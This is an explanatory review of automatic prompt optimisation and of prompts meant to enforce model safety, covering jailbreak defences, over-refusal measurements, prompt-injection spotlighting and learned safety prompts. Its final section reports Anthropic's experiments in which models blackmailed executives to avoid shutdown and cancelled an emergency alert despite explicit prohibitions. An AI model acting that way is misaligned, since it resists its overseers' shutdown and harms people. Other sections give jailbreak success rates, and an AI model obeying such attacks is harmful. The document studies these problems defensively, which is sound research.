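Choosing among finished answers helps only if at least one of them is good. A better prompt makes good answers more likely, but it is hard to predict from a prompt's meaning how well it will work. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), PaLM 2 solved 71.8% of the GSM8K mathematics problems when its answers began with "Let's think step by step", 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together", and 49.4% with a sentence that combined the two. Prompt optimisation therefore tries many wordings and measures the results.

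### The search problem

Let $M_p(x)$ be the model's answer to request $x$ with prompt $p$, and let $\mu$ be a score between 0 and 1 for that answer. The scorer may need extra information $m$, such as the correct answer or a list of rules. The aim is to find

$$p^*=\arg\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{T}}\left[\mu(M_p(x),m)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ stands for the requests that the operator expects. Nobody can calculate this average, because it covers future requests, so the software estimates it from $n$ examples:

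$$\hat s(p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mu(M_p(x_i),m_i)$$

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, add a budget, which is the largest number of answers that the software may generate and score. Besides the examples and the budget, a search needs a scorer and a proposer. The scorer may compare answers with a key, run tests or ask a judge model. The proposer, usually a language model, writes the candidate prompts. Most methods follow the same loop:

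1. Score a hand-written prompt on the examples.
2. Show the proposer earlier prompts, with their scores or some of their mistakes, and ask for new ones.
3. Run the new prompts on a sample of the examples and score the answers.
4. Keep the most promising prompts.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the highest score, preferably on examples that the proposer has not seen.

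The winning prompt's measured accuracy is usually higher than its true accuracy. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 70% and each is tested on 50 examples. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the best of the 20 will appear to be about 82% accurate if the errors are independent. The effect is smaller when all the prompts are tested on the same examples, because they share some of the error. Measuring how good the winning prompt is requires a new set of examples.

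### Proposing prompts from past scores

In Yang and colleagues' method, OPRO, a language model receives the 20 best prompts so far, ordered from worst to best, with their scores and three example problems. It writes eight new prompts, which the software tests on about 260 training problems before updating the list. The model gets no explanation of why a prompt scored badly, so it has to find a pattern in the wordings and scores.

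The search started from "Let's solve the problem", with which the model solved 60.8% of the test problems. By the sixth step it had found "Let's do the math!" (76.3%), and at step 107 it found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" (80.2%). A full run of 200 steps can require about 420,000 scored answers. When the proposer wrote 50 prompts at once without seeing past scores, none beat the starting prompt.

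The PaLM 2 model in this experiment had only been pre-trained, and it solved 34.0% of the problems with no instruction. The gain was smaller for text-bison, a Google model trained to follow instructions. Its best prompt reached 68.5%, compared with 64.4% for "Let's think step by step".

### Written criticism as a gradient

A score contains little information about what went wrong. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, also gave the proposer the model's mistakes. Their method, ProTeGi, imitates gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase the error fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Words have no such direction, so ProTeGi uses a written criticism of the prompt instead:

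1. The software runs the prompt on 64 examples and collects the errors.
2. A model reads four errors at a time and gives four reasons why the prompt could have caused them.
3. For each reason, the model edits the prompt to fix the problem, then paraphrases the new version twice.
4. The software tests a random selection of the new prompts and keeps the best four for the next round.

Keeping four prompts instead of one is called beam search, and it prevents one bad edit from ruining the search. To save computation in step 4, the software spends more tests on promising prompts. It always tests the prompt with the highest value of

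$$Q(p)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(p)}}$$

where $Q(p)$ is the prompt's average score so far, $N(p)$ the number of tests it has had, $t$ the current round and $c$ a constant. A prompt with few tests gets a bonus, as rarely tried continuations do in RAIN. With an average of 50 tests per prompt, this rule led to an F1 of 0.85 on one task, while dividing the tests equally led to 0.77.

ProTeGi improved on the starting prompts by an average of 15.3% across four classification tasks, including hate speech and sarcasm detection. It scored 3.9% higher than a search that only paraphrased prompts. Each test set had just 150 items, and the reported score is the highest among the final four prompts, which overstates the result if the test items were used to choose the best prompt. Performance peaked after about three rounds.

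The comparison with gradients is weak. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) optimised prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic. Giving deliberately wrong answer keys to the model that proposes prompts did not significantly reduce accuracy, whereas a true gradient calculated from wrong answers would make a model worse. Going through the same 30 examples ten times improved the prompts no more than going through them once.

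Melcer and colleagues think the criticism mostly leads to general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short enough to stay within a length limit. The proposer can give such advice whether or not the answer key is right. The study's main comparisons, with 30 runs per method, had about a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, so they could easily have missed a small one. A proposer asked to improve the prompt without seeing any examples raised accuracy on two of the three tests, but feedback from examples usually worked better.

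### Reflection and evolution

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, gives the proposer a fuller record of each failure. It can also optimise systems with several prompts, for instance one to write a search query and another to read the results. The software picks a prompt from a pool, runs it on a few examples and records the model's reasoning, tool use and score, along with any text from the scorer, such as a compiler's error message. A language model reads this record and rewrites one prompt. If the new version does better on the same examples, the software tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool.

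In one question-answering system, the starting prompt for the second search only named its inputs and output. GEPA's version is about a page long. It explains that the first search usually finds only part of the answer and that the second should look for what is missing. For example, if the first document covers one parish, the second search might need to find the population of the whole region.

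GEPA does not always build on the prompt with the best average. In this invented example, three prompts face four validation examples:

| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The software drops C, because A does at least as well on every example. It keeps B, the only prompt that solves example 4. A has the top score on three examples and B on two, so the software builds on A with probability 3/5 and on B with probability 2/5. Across four tasks, this rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, while always building on the best prompt gave 6.1.

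Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights to favour answers that score better than others to the same question. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
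| PUPA (protecting private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA gained 9.6 points on average and GRPO 3.7. GEPA also used only 1,839 to 7,051 scored answers per task, far fewer than GRPO's 24,000. But nearly two thirds of GEPA's gain came from HotpotQA and HoVer, where the system has to search for documents and a page of search advice can help a great deal. GEPA also used the scorer's comments, whereas GRPO received only a number, so part of GEPA's advantage comes from better feedback.

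GRPO did better on AIME, perhaps because instructions cannot supply mathematical skill, but the test has only 30 problems and the gap amounts to fewer than two of them. Prompt search can also make results worse. A variant of GEPA that merges prompts from different branches of the search lowered the IFBench score to 28.2, well below the starting prompt's score.

### Why some tasks hardly improve

Zhaolin Gao, Yu Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, tested GEPA on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and saw an improvement on IFBench but none on AIME. Their explanation starts from the spread of measured scores. Suppose that $N$ prompts have true success rates $p_1,\dots,p_N$ on a set of $K$ examples, and that the software scores $M$ answers to each example. Leaving out a factor close to 1, the expected variance of the measured scores is

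$$\frac{\sigma^2}{KM}+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(p_n-\bar p)^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of a single answer's score and $\bar p$ is the average success rate. The fraction with $KM$ is sampling noise, and the sum measures real differences between prompts. A search can succeed only if the real differences stand out from the noise.

On AIME they did not. Suppose one prompt solves 50% of problems and another solves 55%, and the software scores each prompt on two answers to each of 30 equally hard problems. The better prompt will score lower about 29% of the time, so the search will often keep the wrong one.

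Adding examples reduces the noise, but it can also reduce the real differences between prompts. If one prompt helps with geometry and another with algebra, their averages on a mixed set will be similar. On IFBench, though, a prompt that helped with one request tended to help with others. To avoid the averaging problem on AIME, Zhaolin Gao and colleagues searched for the problems on which prompts differed most. Optimising a prompt on just two of them gave better results on several reasoning tests than using the full set.

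### Rewriting every request

The methods described so far find one prompt for a whole task. Black-Box Prompt Optimization (BPO) rewrites each user's request separately and needs no new search for each task. Cheng and colleagues took 14,395 requests from four public datasets, each with two answers, one of which people or GPT-4 had preferred. ChatGPT compared the two answers and rewrote the request to elicit answers more like the preferred one. Cheng and colleagues then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the pairs of original and rewritten requests. The resulting model can rewrite requests for any other model.

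Cheng and colleagues tested the rewriter on 732 requests from four test sets. GPT-4 compared the answer to the rewritten request with the answer to the original, without being told which was which. The figures are averages over the four sets, and the last column shows the same comparison with Claude as the judge.

| Model | Rewriting better | Tie | Original better | Wins minus losses | With Claude as judge |
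|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.1% | 13.8% | 32.2% | +22.0 | +19.3 |
| GPT-4 | 42.8% | 24.6% | 32.7% | +10.1 | +9.2 |
| Claude 2 | 49.0% | 10.9% | 40.1% | +8.8 | +7.1 |

Rewriting helped all three models, but even with GPT-3.5 Turbo it made nearly a third of the answers worse. For GPT-4 and Claude 2, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the true gain could be small. GPT-4's gain came mainly from one test set, where it was +28, compared with an average of +4 on the other three.

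The preference data were important. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers improved by 22.0 points when the trained rewriter rewrote the requests, but by only 4.6 points when GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote them itself without having learned from the data.

#### Comparison with training the model

Cheng and colleagues also compared rewriting prompts with two ways of training a model on preferences. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the model to earn high scores from a reward model. DPO adjusts the weights to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones, without using a reward model. The table gives wins minus losses for two sizes of Vicuna, with GPT-4 as the judge.

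| Comparison | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|
| PPO against the original model | +7.0 | +8.7 |
| DPO against the original model | +20.4 | +18.1 |
| Rewriting against PPO | +13.8 | +7.9 |
| Rewriting against DPO | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| PPO with rewriting against PPO alone | +14.8 | +12.3 |
| DPO with rewriting against DPO alone | +12.8 | +11.2 |

Cheng and colleagues write that rewriting prompts can outperform both PPO and DPO, but it only tied with DPO. The more useful result is that rewriting still helped models already trained with these methods, so an operator can combine the two. Cheng and colleagues trained the PPO and DPO models themselves, and more careful training might have made those models harder to beat.

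#### Better answers or longer ones?

These results depend on judgements by language models. The GPT-4 judge was told to ignore length but to consider depth and level of detail, and the rewriter often adds requests for both. In one example, a question about what would have happened if Alan Turing had not cracked the Enigma code became, after several rounds of rewriting, a request for a detailed analysis that covered the length of the war, casualties and the Holocaust. GPT-4 also rated the answers of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 with rewriting higher than those of the 70-billion-parameter version without it, by 11.9 points. The smaller model had not gained any knowledge, so the judge may have been rewarding thoroughness. Claude's judgements agreed with GPT-4's, but this is only limited reassurance because both models may favour long answers.

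The rewriter can also change what the user asked for. Cheng and colleagues found rewrites that narrowed a general question too much, contradicted the original request or ignored part of its context. In summarisation tasks, the rewriter sometimes altered the passage the model was supposed to summarise. A bank customer who asks whether a text message is genuine may get a long guide to fraud instead of a yes or no. A judge could still rate that answer highly. An operator could reduce this risk by showing users the rewritten request before the model answers it.

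#### Guides trained on results

Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues (2026), in *EXECTUNE*, replaced judges' preferences with checkable results. A guide model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote a plan for each problem, and a larger model followed it. During training, the guide received a reward when the larger model's answer was correct and a penalty when its plan led to a worse result than no plan. A judge model also checked that plans did not simply contain the answer.

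With the trained guide, Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 70.89% to 93.56%. An untrained guide raised it only to 73.46%, because Claude 3.5 Haiku could not reliably follow the guide's plans. The starting accuracy is low for this test, on which GPT-4 scored 95.5% in Huang and colleagues' 2023 experiments. The plans may therefore have partly made up for a weak original prompt.

### Fitting the examples or the scorer

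A search keeps any wording that raises the score, even if it helps only on the examples used in the search. In OPRO, accuracy on the training examples was often 5 to 20 points higher than on the test examples. When Cheng and colleagues used OPRO to find one prompt for summarisation, the final prompt from one run was a question about the advantages and disadvantages of "this technique", which makes no sense for most texts. In their test on varied requests, OPRO's prompts lowered quality in more than half of the categories.

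Holding back some examples protects against this problem but not against a flaw in the scorer, which affects every example. Melcer and colleagues found such a flaw in their logic puzzles about who is telling the truth. In some puzzles this can't be determined, and the correct answer is "unknown". One of the most successful prompts falsely stated that the puzzles always have definite answers. The model had been answering "unknown" far too often, so discouraging that answer raised accuracy. Melcer and colleagues traced the instruction to a model acting as critic, which had invented a definite solution to a puzzle that had none.

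This resembles the over-optimisation of a reward model, except that an operator can read the prompt and spot the false statement. The statement would be harmful in a system that relies on the model to abstain when it lacks the answer. If the scorer for a bank's assistant gives no credit for abstaining, prompt optimisation may select a prompt that makes the assistant guess.

### Moving a prompt to another model

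Operators change models often, and the best prompt wording for one model may not suit the next. On GSM8K, a longer version of "Let's think step by step" scored 13 points lower than the original with PaLM 2, but about the same with text-bison.

Agrawal and colleagues took the prompts that GEPA had found for Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini, a model from OpenAI. They raised its average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. This average hides a large difference between tasks:

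| Gain for GPT-4.1 Mini, in points | Prompts from Qwen3 8B | Prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 27.7 | 31.0 |
| HoVer | 8.3 | 5.3 |
| PUPA | 11.5 | 15.9 |
| IFBench | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| LiveBench-Math | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 10.0 |

The borrowed prompts kept about 91% of the total gain on the top three tasks, but less than a third on the bottom three. A likely reason is that prompts for tasks such as HotpotQA describe the task, which is the same for any model, while prompts for mathematics compensate for one model's tendencies. The differences on single tasks may be partly due to chance. Still, an operator who switches models should at least score the old prompt again, and keep the examples and scorer to allow a new search.

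### Choosing a prompt for one answer or for many

A prompt that works best for a single answer may not be the best when the system generates several. Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models*, illustrate this with majority voting, which picks the most common answer. Their example has two prompts and two questions. The table shows the chance of a correct result, assuming each question has two possible answers and the software breaks ties at random.

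| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, one answer | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| Prompt B, one answer | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Prompt A, ten votes | 27% | 99.9% | 63% |
| Prompt B, ten votes | 77% | 77% | 77% |

Prompt A is better for single answers, but prompt B is much better with ten votes. Voting makes a correct result more likely if the model is right more than half the time, and less likely if it is right less often than that. It therefore lowers A's accuracy on question 1 and can barely raise it on question 2. Mahmud and colleagues saw a similar reversal with Llama 3.3 70B on mathematics problems, where the best prompt with a few votes was not the best with more.

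Their algorithm chooses the prompt and the number of answers together. It tests many combinations and drops the worse half in each round. It saves computation by reusing answers, so 32 answers to one question can also serve as eight groups of four. Each combination's score is the quality of its results minus a penalty for generating the answers. On six tasks, two of them artificial, the algorithm beat methods that optimised only the prompt by up to 50%, but part of that advantage comes from generating more answers. The algorithm beat choosing the prompt first and the number of answers afterwards by up to 25%, which is a fairer measure of the benefit of choosing them together. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, choosing them separately worked about as well.

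An operator who plans to use best-of-n, which shows users the best of several answers, should score prompts by the quality of the selected answer. The prompt with the highest average quality across all answers may not produce the best selected answers.

### Do stronger models still gain?

More capable models may need less help from a prompt, but the evidence is mixed. Cheng and colleagues' rewriter helped GPT-4 less than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it gave Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters similar gains of 16.8 to 18.1 points. GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 12.2 points and that of Qwen3 8B, which started lower, by 9.6.

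The gain also depends on the quality of the starting prompt. *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on GPT-4o-mini, using five sets of questions. With no special prompt, the model scored 61.6 on average. The best hand-written style of prompt, which asks the model to consider the general principle first, scored 65.0. OPRO reached 66.6, and TextGrad, a later method based on written criticism, reached 63.9. The search thus added at most 1.6 points to what a person could get by trying a few well-known techniques.

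Xiang and colleagues' method scored 66.9, about the same as OPRO, but the search cost $0.15 per dataset instead of $4.51. The method uses only three sample questions, and it needs no answer key because a judge model compares the answers from the old and new prompts.

Newer models may need a shorter search. OPRO kept finding better prompts for PaLM 2 over dozens of steps, while most of the improvement for Claude 3.7 Sonnet came almost immediately. Melcer and colleagues suggest that recent models write a fairly complex prompt on the first attempt, so later steps add less.

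Newer models are still sensitive to wording. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for prompts that lowered GPT-5 Mini's accuracy without changing the task. Adding a few irrelevant facts to the prompt, such as the length of the Nile, reduced the model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. In most responses, the model copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in.

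These experiments only used models from 2025 or earlier, so it is unclear how much the strongest current models would gain from prompt optimisation. It will probably stay useful where the prompt supplies information that no model could have in advance, such as what a bank's search tool returns or how the bank wants its staff to phrase a refusal.

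## Prompts meant to enforce safety

Operators also use prompts to keep a model from causing harm, even when users are trying to defeat those prompts. Such a prompt can be ordinary text or a learned sequence of vectors, and a program can keep revising it.

### Reminders around a request

The simplest safety prompt tells the model to behave responsibly. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) placed one such instruction before the user's message and another after it. Both told ChatGPT to be responsible and not to generate harmful or misleading content. The name "self-reminder" comes from psychology and refers to cues people use to help themselves keep to an intention.

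Xie and colleagues combined 58 known attack prompts with 10 harmful instructions and ran each of the 580 combinations five times. The last column, calculated here from the averages, shows how much the reminder reduced the odds of a successful attack (successes per failure).

| Model | Successful attacks, no reminder | Successful attacks, with reminder | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2% | 19.3% | 8.5 |
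| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% | 5.1 |
| Vicuna | 86.7% | 69.6% | 2.8 |
| Llama 2 | 14.2% | 5.0% | 3.2 |

The starting success rate of attacks on ChatGPT is high partly because Xie and colleagues kept only attack prompts that worked on it more than 20% of the time. They think the reminder did little for Vicuna because a reminder can only bring out values a model has already learned, and Vicuna's developers had not trained it to avoid harm. But the odds of a successful attack fell almost as much for Vicuna as for Llama 2, whose developers had put much more work into safety. The success rate of attacks on Vicuna probably fell so little partly because it started so high.

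Putting the reminder both before and after the message worked better than putting it in only one of those places. On 11 of 12 ordinary language tasks, the reminder changed ChatGPT's score by less than three points. On the other, judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.0%, perhaps because the more cautious model chose "neutral" too often. None of these tasks involves sensitive requests, so they provide little evidence about over-refusal.

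The reminder still helps newer models, but less reliably. *SDGO* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested it against four kinds of attack. The reminder cut the attacks' average success rate from 34% to 11% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 81% to 41% on Qwen2.5 7B. On the Qwen model, it cut one kind of attack's success rate from 88% to 2%, but another's only from 93% to 74%.

Ding and colleagues also found that models often recognise a harmful request and answer it anyway. Qwen2.5 72B classified every request in one set of attacks as harmful, but resisted only 21% of them when asked to respond. This favours a separate check over a reminder, since the model already had the knowledge that a reminder is meant to elicit. They instead used reinforcement learning to train models to answer in line with their own classifications, which reduced the attacks' success rate to 0% on both smaller models. However,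 the training used the same four kinds of attack as the test, so the comparison favours this method.

### Why an instruction guarantees nothing

A model receives the system prompt, the user's message, any documents and its own earlier replies as one sequence of tokens. Special markers separate the parts, and developers train models to prioritise the system prompt. But no separate mechanism inside the model enforces the rules in the system prompt. They affect the next-token probabilities, as does everything else in the sequence.

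As a simplified picture, let $p$ be the chance that the model breaks a rule without the instruction and $p'$ the chance with it. The instruction shifts the logarithm of the odds by some amount $s$:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}-s$$

If $s$ is 2.2, roughly the reminder's average effect on ChatGPT, the instruction divides the odds of breaking the rule by nine. A 1% chance of breaking it falls to 0.1%, but a 99% chance falls only to 92%. No finite $s$ brings the chance to zero. In practice, $s$ varies with the rest of the text, and an attacker looks for text that makes it small.

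*Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (Mu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how well models obey rules that a program can check, such as never revealing a password. Its test, RuLES, has 14 scenarios with up to three rules each. GPT-4 scored almost perfectly, but most of the more than 100 other models broke rules in a significant share of cases. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model kept to the rule only 38.5% of the time when users simply asked it to do something forbidden.

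Moving the rules from the user's message to the system prompt made little difference. On a scale of 0 to 10, it raised the scores of GPT models by at most 0.5 points and lowered those of Claude and Llama 2 chat models by up to 0.3. The official chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, which had safety training, followed the rules less well than the base models did. Training a model to refuse dangerous topics evidently does not teach it to obey whatever rule an operator writes. These models are old, and newer ones may do much better on such simple tests. The same kind of search that improves prompts can also find prompts that get around safety measures, so a good score on ordinary requests does not show whether a rule will withstand a determined attacker.

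### Learned safety prompts

When a model reads text, it first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. In Mistral 7B, an open model, each embedding contains 4,096 numbers. A written prompt can use only these embeddings, while a soft prompt consists of vectors learned through training, which can take any values.

Suppose that the training data contain requests $x$, each with a safe and helpful answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$. The DPO method, which normally changes a model's weights, can also train a soft prompt $P$. If $\pi$ is the unchanged model, the loss can take the form

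$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x,P)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x,P)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns a score into a probability and $\beta$ is a constant. Each fraction shows how much the soft prompt has changed the probability of an answer. If it has changed neither, the loss is 0.69. If it makes the good answer 1,000 times as likely and the bad one 1,000 times less likely, the loss falls to 0.22 with $\beta=0.1$. The software works backwards through the model to calculate how each number in $P$ affects the loss, then adjusts those numbers and leaves the weights alone.

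Soft prompts require access to the model's inputs as vectors. A hosted service usually accepts only text and looks up the embeddings itself, so a customer cannot insert a vector that belongs to no token. Soft prompts therefore suit operators who run an open model themselves. They are also unreadable, so an operator cannot spot a bad instruction in one. Melcer and colleagues were able to spot one in a written prompt, which falsely described their logic puzzles.

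#### Matching the prompt to the risk

A single soft prompt for all harmful requests tends to produce the same uninformative refusal each time. HiRoute (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) combines a shared prompt with prompts for particular risks. In early tests on Mistral, one shared prompt made 91.5% of answers safe, and the safe answers scored 5.3 for helpfulness. Prompts chosen by risk scored 7.4 for helpfulness, but only 71.0% of answers were safe.

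A small classifier, the router, reads the model's internal representation of each request. If it gives the request more than a 95% chance of being harmless, the model answers without any safety prompt. Otherwise, the router also scores four risks: cybercrime, economic crime, privacy violations and violence. The software divides each score $p_k$ by the sum of all four and uses the results to mix the risk-specific prompts:

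$$P_f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{4}\frac{p_k}{p_1+p_2+p_3+p_4}\,P_k$$

A request for help in stealing from a bank customer might score 0.9 for economic crime, 0.6 for privacy, 0.3 for cybercrime and 0 for violence. The mixture would then be half the economic crime prompt, a third the privacy prompt and a sixth the cybercrime prompt. The model receives the request followed by this mixture of 5 vectors and the shared prompt of 15 vectors. Training adjusts the router and 35 vectors, 15 shared and 5 for each of the four risks. For Mistral, these vectors contain about 143,000 numbers.

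The table compares HiRoute with RPO, an earlier method that adds the same optimised defensive text to every request. The safety column averages scores on three sets of harmful requests, as judged by GPT-5.4. Over-refusal is the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model refused, and the last column shows accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | Prompt | Safe answers | Over-refusal | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
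| Mistral 7B | None | 53.2% | 1.2% | 51.0% |
| | RPO | 91.5% | 40.5% | 46.5% |
| | HiRoute | 93.2% | 2.5% | 48.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | None | 91.8% | 1.3% | 11.3% |
| | RPO | 96.4% | 23.3% | 10.3% |
| | HiRoute | 97.7% | 3.0% | 9.2% |
| Zephyr 7B | None | 40.2% | 3.0% | 22.0% |
| | RPO | 91.9% | 36.5% | 16.5% |
| | HiRoute | 94.8% | 7.0% | 20.0% |

HiRoute was only one to three points safer than RPO, but it refused far fewer harmless requests. Most of that advantage probably comes from the router, which lets a model answer clearly harmless requests as it normally would. The router makes some mistakes, since accuracy fell slightly even on harmless school mathematics. Raising the threshold for skipping the safety prompts from 50% to 95% increased Mistral's share of safe answers on one set of attacks from 82.0% to 95.0%, but lowered its mathematics accuracy from 50.5% to 48.0%.

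Chen and colleagues say they chose the threshold on separate data, but the two figures at 95% are identical to those in the final test, so the data may not have been separate. Against optimised attacks developed on other models, HiRoute raised the average share of safe answers from 34.6% to 88.3%, so about one attack in eight still worked. The method also depends on the router recognising risks outside its four categories, and Chen and colleagues mostly tested single messages rather than conversations.

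### Changing the vectors of one request

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, a study from April 2026, do not train a prompt in advance. Their software slightly changes the embeddings of the user's own request until the model's answer becomes harmless:

1. The model answers the request, and OpenAI's moderation service scores the answer for several kinds of harm. The highest score counts.
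2. If the score is below 0.1, the software stops and leaves the answer as it is.
3. Otherwise, the software makes several copies of the embeddings, adds different random noise to each, has the model answer every copy and scores the answers.
4. It uses the scores to estimate which change would reduce harm fastest, moves the embeddings a small step that way and returns to step 1, up to ten times.

If $X$ contains the embeddings, $\Phi(X)$ is the harm score of the resulting answer, $U_i$ is the noise for copy $i$ and $\mu$ sets the size of the noise, the estimated direction of increasing harm is

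$$g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

and the software moves $X$ the opposite way. Suppose the first answer scores 0.60 and two noisy copies score 0.40 and 0.65. The step goes towards the noise that lowered the score and, with a quarter of the weight, away from the noise that raised it. A further rule keeps the new embeddings close to the old ones. The changes are so small that the nearest token to each vector stays the same, so the request would still read exactly as the user wrote it.

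Saglam and Kalogerias tested five models on 2,000 adversarial requests. The number of requests with flagged answers fell from 218 to 0 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 165 to 0 for Qwen3 14B, but only from 278 to 59 for Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model. Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that a small change may not be enough to get a harmless answer from a model with weak safety training. Another method, which adds random noise without a direction and takes a majority vote, did little and left 199 of the Llama answers flagged.

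The zeros are weaker evidence of safety than they appear, because the same moderation service guided the search and judged the result. The software keeps searching until that service gives a low score, so a low final score is almost guaranteed. An answer that was harmful in a way the service doesn't detect would count as a success, and the same problem occurs when a reward model is over-optimised. The models also wrote only 128 tokens per answer, and harm could appear later in a longer one.

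An operator could also reach zero flagged answers by blocking every answer that the service flags. Changing the embeddings may instead give the user a useful answer, but the main results don't measure how often that happens. On 210 harmless requests with unusual wording, the harm scores did not rise, but a needless refusal would also have scored low. Needless refusals are probably limited, though, because the software doesn't change any answer that scores below 0.1 at the start. When it does intervene, it takes an average of about 12 seconds for Llama and 28 for Qwen.

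### Instructions that a program revises

Operators who can send a model only text can still automate the writing of safety instructions. Enmo Safety, the wrapper that Khan and colleagues described in November 2026, combines a standing safety prompt, extra guidance for requests that match certain patterns, and a check on the output. It also marks outside documents as data that the model should not obey, a technique called spotlighting. A program improves the wrapper in rounds:

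1. The wrapped model answers test requests, and the software collects harmful answers, cases where the model obeyed instructions planted in a document, and refusals of harmless requests.
2. A second model reads up to eight of these failures and proposes one change.
3. Fixed rules reject certain changes, such as an instruction to "always comply".
4. The software tests the remaining changes on separate requests. It keeps a change only if unsafe answers do not increase, refusals of harmless requests rise by two percentage points at most, and at least one of the two rates improves.

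In the first experiment, only two of 11 different proposals survived, and both told the model to refuse less. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the model used in the search, the finished wrapper left the unsafe rate at 1.8% and lowered refusals of harmless requests from 25.2% to 23.4%. On GPT-5.3-Codex, the unsafe rate rose from 8.0% to 13.3%. The test was too small to rule out chance, but Khan and colleagues concluded that instructions against over-refusal can act as permissions. One of the two proposals began "For benchmark tool-use tasks", a sign that the search was tailoring prompts to the test.

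Khan and colleagues then tested each change on both models and limited the permissive instructions to requests with no detected sign of danger. On 290 new requests, the revised wrapper lowered Haiku's unsafe rate from 2.8% to 0.5% and left its refusals unchanged. GPT-5.3-Codex's unsafe rate went from 2.3% to 1.9%, and its refusals of harmless requests fell from 13.3% to 5.3%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

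The clearest safety gains came in the later test on six models, where the unsafe rate fell significantly on the two weakest. These were two of 18 comparisons. If nothing had a real effect and the comparisons were independent, two or more would reach the usual 5% threshold about 23% of the time. The results are therefore thin evidence that a wrapper helps weaker models most, though the idea is plausible.

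When Khan and colleagues removed or reworded the permissive instructions, all four models tested refused more harmless tasks that involve software tools. The increase ranged from 4 to 28 percentage points, or one to seven tasks out of 25. Harmful completions of tasks involving these tools fell on most models, but the overall unsafe rate did not change significantly. The newest version uses the reworded text despite the additional refusals.

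The patterns may have contributed little, since the models handled attacks that matched a pattern no more safely than attacks that did not. Spotlighting was more useful, and on its own it stopped all six models from obeying planted instructions. But it could not replace the full safety prompt. When Khan and colleagues shortened the prompt for requests with no detected danger, GPT-5.3-Codex's unsafe answers on the development set rose from two to eight.

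### When a rule conflicts with a goal

Written rules are harder to enforce when the rest of the context gives the model a reason to break them. In Anthropic's 2025 *Agentic Misalignment* experiments, Lynch and colleagues placed models in fictional companies where the models could read internal emails and act on their own. The emails could reveal that the company planned to shut the model down and that an executive was having an affair. Models blackmailed people in up to 96% of runs (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). In another scenario, most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let a manager die.

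The researchers then added explicit prohibitions, such as "Do not jeopardize human safety", to the system prompt. This made harmful actions less common but did not eliminate them. The Decoder summarized the result as "Simple rules aren't enough", and The Jerusalem Post wrote that models frequently disobeyed explicit instructions. The scenarios were artificial, so the rates do not predict how often models will blackmail people in normal use. But the prohibitions were clear and directly relevant, so vague wording is unlikely to explain the failures.

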